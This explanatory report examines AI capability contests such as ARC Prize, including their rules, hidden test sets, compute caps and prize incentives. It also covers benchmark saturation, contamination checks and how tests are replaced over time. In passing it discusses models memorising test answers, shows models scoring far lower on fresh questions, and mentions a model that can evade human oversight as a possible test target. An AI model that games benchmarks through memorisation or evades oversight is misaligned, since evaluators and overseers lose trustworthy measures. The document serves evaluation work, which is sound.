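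Since 2025, the public leaderboard has therefore shown scores on one hidden set, while scores on a second hidden set have decided the prizes. ARC Prize reveals the scores on the second set only once, after the contest closes. On that set, the lucky version in the example would fall back to about 24%. A cap on entries reduces the same risk, since every score gives a team feedback. In 2026, teams averaged about 12 entries each. With 12 versions instead of 100, luck would add about six points instead of ten.

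A second hidden set can't help if its tasks resemble the public ones too closely. ARC Prize suspected this flaw when Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code unprompted. The ARC-AGI-3 games seem less prone to it. According to ARC Prize, the third-placed team in a mid-contest round in June found that its results on the public games did not reliably predict its place on the leaderboard.

Limits on computing stop teams from getting a high score by brute force, which was a danger with the older puzzles. In a 2020 contest, teams that used computers to search through huge numbers of possible programs together solved 49% of the hidden tasks. In 2025, each ARC-AGI-2 entry ran on four graphics processors, using computing that ARC Prize valued at about $50. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that such an entry must solve about 340 grids in 12 hours, and that a model with 27 billion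 parameters can write about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) for each grid in that time. The rules permit two answers per grid, but there is time for only one attempt of that length.

Entries also run without internet access, so the hidden tasks can't leak to a developer's server. This excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which are available only online. ARC-AGI-3 entrants must pack an open model and all its software into the submission and run it on one processor for nine hours, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes.

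ARC Prize requires teams to publish their code to win a prize. In 2024 MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so first prize went to a team with 53.5%. Since 2025, teams have had to publish before they learn their final score, so they can't see the result and then decide the method is too valuable to share. Published code also lets outsiders check whether a winner used a shortcut. However, the requirement keeps some strong teams away, and ARC Prize admitted in 2024 that its incentives did not suit well-funded startups.

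A team may also hide a good idea until the last day. In 2026 the foundation set aside $75,000 for the best ARC-AGI-3 entries that teams published during the contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Tufa Labs took first place in the June round with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs still won the final contest in December, so a team that shares its work early can still win.

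Score thresholds reserve the largest prizes for major advances. The ARC Grand Prize required 85% and went unclaimed in 2024 and 2025, when the money carried over. A fixed threshold also makes it clear to the public whether anyone has succeeded, but it doesn't account for measurement error. Chen's 91.25% on 120 tasks has a 95% interval that begins at about 85%, so a team that scored 86% could easily have a true success rate below the threshold. A programme that uses a contest to award a capability level should apply its threshold to the lower end of the score's 95% interval.

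No set of rules anticipates every trick, so ARC Prize awards its prizes at its own discretion after a technical review. The conditions for the top ARC-AGI-2 prize of $425,000 in 2026 included an interview and a requirement on the type of solution. Discretion protects the organiser from a winner who follows the rules literally but defeats their purpose, but it also requires entrants to trust the organiser. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered a bonus of $200,000 to the first eligible team to reach 85%, but Faisal reports that four teams shared $150,000. There may be a good reason for the change, but a public programme should announce and explain such changes and let entrants appeal to someone outside the jury.

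Prizes for papers reward ideas that don't yet score well. In 2025 the ARC Prize jury gave each paper up to five points for each of six qualities: accuracy, generality, contribution to progress, explanation of why the method works, completeness and novelty. The contest score counted only towards accuracy, one-sixth of the total. The first prize for a paper was $50,000, twice the first prize for a score. The paper prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a tiny model with 7 million parameters that solved only 8% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize does not publish the jury's points, so outsiders can't check how the jury weighed the six qualities.

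### Why the winner may not be the strongest system

A team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which it had trained further for the puzzles. The model solved 24% of the tasks at a cost of $0.20 each. At the same time, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 per task. The winning score was less than half the higher of these, so the contest result alone would have understated what AI could do.

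By late 2026 the gap between commercial models and contest entries on ARC-AGI-2 had shrunk to less than five points, since ARC Prize's *Results* gives 95.8% for GPT-6.2. The true gap may be even smaller, because the two groups faced different hidden tasks. On ARC-AGI-3 the gap was still wide.

The rules explain much of the difference, because they shape what entrants spend their time on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, which was far too large for the hardware, so Frieder removed parts of the model, stored many of the remaining numbers in only three bits each and retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. This is impressive engineering, but a company with a data centre would not need most of it.

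A contest score can also make AI look more capable than it is in general, because entrants have months to adapt their systems to one kind of task. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that solved 35.69% of ARC-AGI-2 on the public leaderboard. Frieder's model is more than 2,000 times larger. A system as small as the one Faisal mentions may be excellent at coloured grids and useless for anything else, so its score is weak evidence of reasoning ability in other fields.

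The unclaimed prize for ARC-AGI-3 is a misleading guide to what AI can do. The foundation offers $700,000 for a score of 100%, and no entrant earned it in 2026. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had already scored 100% with the Provider Adapter in November. It was ineligible because its developer does not publish it and it does not run offline. In 2024 ARC Prize had called the fact that its puzzles went unbeaten in a five-month contest "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". That inference is sound only if the strongest systems are eligible and their owners want the prize. Otherwise, a contest can show that AI has reached a given level, but an unclaimed prize doesn't show that AI has fallen short of it.

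A contest like this is a good measure of how far an ability has spread. ARC Prize paid about $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness in September, and the model scored 62.7%. Three months later, a contest entry scored 72.56% on other hidden games with one processor and nine hours. Anyone can now download that entry and use it without a company's permission. This is a separate and useful fact for a government, which can ask a company to restrict a commercial model but can't recall a published one.

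### Whether contests speed up what they measure

An organiser who pays people to pass a test of some ability is also paying them to create that ability. ARC Prize does this openly. Its goals for 2026 include accelerating "the discovery of AGI", and it argues in its 2025 review that the most useful benchmarks come from teams that want to drive progress. The OECD, by contrast, wants to inform governments, and a programme that sped up AI development would badly serve a government that wants time to prepare.

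Some evidence suggests that contests redirect research. In 2024 ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on its puzzles, and had heard of similar efforts inside large companies. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores for their models. These accounts come from ARC Prize, which has an interest in showing its influence, but the companies' reports are public.

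It is much harder to show that the contests made AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. Commercial models reached higher scores in 2025 and 2026 without competing for the prizes. Tufa Labs attributed the gains in its June entry to better underlying models and to using images as well as text. It also found that its hand-built tools made the results worse. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from general progress in AI, which the entrants then used.

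A test can speed up progress even when nobody offers a prize for passing it. ARC Prize's 2025 review says that AI can reliably master a type of task if the underlying model knows enough about the field and there is a way to check success. A new test with automatic scoring provides that check. Turn Bench, for example, immediately detects whether a player has won, so a developer could use its games to train a model as well as to test it. The danger is greatest at the missing levels, where developers often have no such check yet. Competitions to build tests are therefore not necessarily safer than competitions to solve them.

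The usual reply is that AI systems will gain new abilities whether or not anyone tests for them, and that without a test governments will find out late. ARC Prize calls its puzzles a "scientific canary" for progress in AI reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 provided this kind of warning in 2026, when the best score rose from below 1% in March to about 30% in late July and almost 100% in early September. An annual expert survey could have missed the whole rise. But a warning is useful only if someone is prepared to act on it, and the rise from 30% took less than six weeks, which is very little time for a government to respond.

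The reply is a good argument for testing but not for prizes, and ARC Prize's own records suggest that prizes aren't needed to find out what AI can do. In 2024 the foundation ran a second leaderboard with no prize money that allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing. Its best score was 53.6%, close to the contest's 55.5%. In the two years since, the highest scores have come from outside the contest.

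A programme can therefore measure AI systems without paying anyone for a high score. It would choose the systems itself and run them on hidden tasks. It would publish a few examples to show what the test is like, but no large practice set that developers could use for training. Developers would still have some incentive to seek high scores, since a high score is good advertising. Publishing only the level each system has reached, not a ranking or an exact score, would give them less reason to compete for every extra point. But with most tasks hidden, fewer outsiders could spot mistakes in them, so the programme would depend more on its paid reviewers.

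The choice between the two kinds of competition should depend on the ability being tested. A prize for building a household robot that can help someone dress is easy to defend, because many people would benefit if one arrived a year early. A programme should not offer a prize for building a model that can evade human oversight. It could still pay people to write tests for that ability, but it should choose the writers itself and keep their work secret, because an open hackathon would make the tests available to anyone who wanted to train a model to pass them.

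## Replacing tests as AI systems master or memorise them

AI systems can make even a well-hidden test obsolete within months, either by gaining the ability it measures or by memorising its questions. A programme that tracks AI for years has to keep replacing its tests while keeping results from different years comparable.

### How quickly recent tests wore out

The mathematics problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, can take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, solved 6.3% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%) in a revised version. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol later that month.

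Humanity's Last Exam lasted somewhat longer. Its makers meant it to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI, according to Scale Labs. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced it in January 2025, when the best models scored below 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The makers have also issued a refined set, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis describes as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it by October, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, so the new set may not last long either.

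The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had compromised its hardest range without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened this network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

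| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Below 10%, January 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | 22 months |
| UK cyber ranges | Smallest range beaten, April 2026 | Hardest range beaten, by December 2026 | 8 months |

In the December cyber test, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. Both models did original security research during the test, so the error can't explain the whole result, but the institute would have to repeat the test without the error to show that the models can beat the range as designed. The two scores on Humanity's Last Exam are not directly comparable because only the later model had tools.

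Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a best score of 13%, by GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. A perfect mathematician might have scored only 62% on the old version, so 38% was a better result than it seemed. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version. Even so, the best models went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them in little more than a year.

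### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. Their definition of saturation requires the best scores to be near the ceiling as well as statistically indistinguishable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still low, the benchmark has only stagnated. They measure saturation with an index from 0 to 1:

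index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions. In the results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, the best score is 96.0% and the fifth-best is 93.7%. These scores give an index of 0.93, or "very high", but with the true number of questions it would be 0.34, or "moderate". When the team made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence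 of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had remained unsaturated, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98.5% on its first version and 95.0% on its second.

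Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping questions private does not prevent saturation. Their evidence is weak because only four of their benchmarks were private, but the conclusion makes sense. Secrecy stops a system from memorising the answers, but the system can still acquire the ability being tested.

The index is a poor guide for tests of the OECD's missing levels. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. If five models all scored 2% on a new level 5 test, the index would be close to 1, as if they had mastered it. A programme should look at the scores as well as the gaps between them.

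### Which level a slow test should aim for

The OECD fixed its ratings in November 2024, published them seven months later and planned to start developing tests in 2027. If development begins in January 2027 and takes two years, the first results will arrive in January 2029, 50 months after the ratings were fixed. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 6.3% to 97.6% in 14 months. If scores rose as fast on a test that took two years to develop, and the best system could already score 6% when development began, the test would be obsolete ten months before it was ready.

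Nobody has measured how long AI takes to climb one OECD level, because the OECD has not published updated ratings. The table shows the lowest level that AI would not have reached by January 2029 at each of three assumed speeds. It assumes that AI had only just reached its rated level in November 2024 and that each level takes the same time to climb.

| Time per level | Scale rated 2 in 2024 | Scale rated 3 in 2024 |
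|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Level 5, for 4 more months | None; AI reached level 5 in November 2027 |
| 36 months | Level 4, for 22 more months | Level 5, for 22 more months |
| 60 months | Level 3, for 10 more months | Level 4, for 10 more months |

At the middle speed, a two-year test has to aim two levels above the 2024 rating, because a test of the next level up would be 14 months late. At the fastest speed, no two-year test would be worth starting for a scale rated 3. Robots are probably improving more slowly than language models, so a manipulation test could reasonably aim at level 3 or 4, and a language test should probably aim at level 5.

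But the top levels are also the hardest to describe and score. The programme could partly avoid this problem by choosing the difficulty late. Most of the time for the museum test goes into creating the fictional country, building the email system and training graders, all of which would serve tasks at several levels. The designers could do this work first and write the final tasks in the last few months, when they know what AI can do. They should include some tasks from the level below, so that the first results aren't all zeros.

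### Signs that a system has memorised the answers

Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for the test questions, although a search for matching text misses paraphrased or translated questions. Few developers publish their data, so outside testers usually have to look for signs of contamination in the system's behaviour.

| Method | Sign of contamination | Why it can mislead |
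|---|---|---|
| Compare exposed questions with held-out ones | Higher scores on the exposed questions | Small sets hide real differences |
| Compare old questions with fresh ones | Lower scores on the fresh questions | The fresh questions may be harder |
| Read the system's reasoning | Details that the prompt did not contain | A system may not write down what it remembers |
| Check when the answers became public | The answer appeared before training ended | The system may have solved the problem anyway |

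The third method showed that Gemini 3 was using a colour code from the ARC puzzles that nobody had given it. Such evidence is convincing, but failing to find it proves little.

GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To check this result, OpenAI tested Astra on a new set of flaws from June to August 2026, and it scored 39.0%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% on the original set to 5.5% on the new one. The models may have remembered published details of the older flaws, or the new flaws may be harder to exploit. Human experts could help determine which by attempting both sets. If they did equally well on each, memory would be the more likely explanation.

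In two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and five of the 20 held-out ones, so there was no sign that OpenAI's access gave the model an advantage. But these samples are too small to rule one out. If a system solves about half of the questions, a tester needs roughly 390 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage, and few difficult benchmarks are that large.

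For its benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems, Epoch AI plans to remove any problem that someone solved before a model's training ended, and to compare all models on the rest. This works without access to the training data, but it shrinks the test. Of the 68 problems, 17 had been solved by late October, which leaves 51 for models trained after that. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, so a score on the 51 isn't comparable with an earlier score on all 68.

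These methods can expose serious contamination, but none can prove that a system is free of it. Replacing the questions is safer than trying to show that a system was not trained on them.

### Fresh questions and comparable scores

A programme can keep a bank of hidden tasks and use a different selection in each round. The museum test could use 150 new tasks per round and carry over 50. At the earlier prices of $500 to write a task and $150 to measure human performance on it, the new tasks would cost $97,500 per round. Competitions can collect questions cheaply at first. According to Epoch AI, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. That comes to $200 per question, not counting the cost of checking them.

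Computers can also generate variants of a question from a template, so each extra question takes very little work. Memorising particular answers doesn't help a system with new variants, but learning a trick that works on every variant does. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between benchmarks built from templates and other benchmarks.

Variants can also extend a test's life by allowing stricter scoring. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple prompts in families of four for *Humanity's First Exam*. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right.

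Changing the questions makes scores hard to compare over time. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November 2026, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The firm had switched to harder tests in between, so the slightly lower score does not show that progress had stopped.

The 50 tasks that the museum test carries over would solve this problem. Test designers call them anchor items because they connect the old version to the new one. If systems score as well as before on the anchors but worse on the new tasks, the new tasks are harder, and the programme can use item response theory to adjust the scores. The anchors must stay secret. If they leak, newer systems will do too well on them, the new tasks will look harder than they are, and the adjustment will inflate every new system's score.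 The programme should drop any anchor that suddenly becomes much easier than the others.

Unlike school examiners, AI testers can also give the new test to exactly the same test-takers as the old one. Suppose several older models score 73% on the old version and 50% on the new one. By the item response theory formula (with a = 1), the new version is one unit harder, so a newer model that scores 73% on it would have scored about 88% on the old version. Open-weight models are best for this because developers withdraw their commercial ones. The reference models need replacing too, because a score of zero on the new version can't show how much harder it is.

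### Harder tests built in advance

Epoch AI had a successor ready when FrontierMath Tier 4 became too easy. It launched the Erdős benchmark on 1 September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which had scored almost perfectly on Tier 4, scored 3%. The gap in difficulty between the two tests is so wide that a model could become much better than Astra at mathematics and still solve only a few more Erdős problems. A programme should also have tests of intermediate difficulty, so that each new test begins to show differences between models before the previous one stops.

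Building tests before they are needed means paying for tests that may go unused for a year, and harder tests are often more expensive to grade. Epoch AI reports that the second round of First Proof, a set of research problems with unpublished solutions, needed 30 expert referees to grade 39 submissions. The organisers would have to pay for similar grading each time they tested a new system.

If no successor is ready, a saturated test may still provide some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compared how two systems had solved tasks that both got right. The researchers used these comparisons to predict the systems' ability on harder tasks. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every new system matched the average older one.

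That is an easy standard to beat, but in four of ten comparisons in mathematics and science, the method did no better than the simple assumption. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, the kind of breakthrough that the OECD most wants to notice. The method also loses much of its accuracy in coding, cybersecurity and science if the judge can't see the system's reasoning, which commercial developers often hide. It could help a programme decide which test to build next, but it shouldn't determine a level.

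### Correcting faulty tasks

Mistakes in a test matter more as systems approach a perfect score, because they may account for a larger share of the remaining failures. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in even more of them. AI reviewers can therefore find many faults cheaply, but people still have to confirm them and look for others.

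Correcting a benchmark often leaves the rankings much the same. Epoch AI found similar rankings after its update, according to Digital Applied, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the same after improving its grading in August. But whether a system reaches a capability level depends on its score, not its rank. If 38% of the tasks are faulty, as in the original Tier 4, even a perfect system may fall short of a 90% pass mark.

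When only the answer key is wrong, the programme can mark its saved answers again at almost no cost. When the question itself is wrong, the programme has to run the systems again. Some may no longer be available, in which case it would also have to remove the question from the old results. A reserve of checked tasks can supply replacements. Humanity's Last Exam used one to replace some of the questions it had removed because models could find the answers by searching the web.

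### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark before they release it. Otherwise an organiser may keep a famous test too long, or drop one just as an unwelcome result appears.

Changing tests too often also makes an index less stable. In 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 4 of its index in January, 4.1 in June, 4.2 in September and 5 in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, then decided that the index had to keep up with the models. The September update removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and doubled the weight of private test sets to 40%.

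A programme that assigns levels needs fewer changes, because it doesn't have to distinguish between the best systems. Once systems from two developers have passed a level 3 test in two successive rounds with different tasks, the programme could announce that AI has reached level 3 and stop running the test regularly. If it suspects that the tasks have leaked, it should replace them and repeat the test before announcing anything.

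The programme should keep the tasks secret even after it retires the test. Cheaper systems and models that anyone can download will reach level 3 later than the best commercial ones, and a government may want to know when they do.
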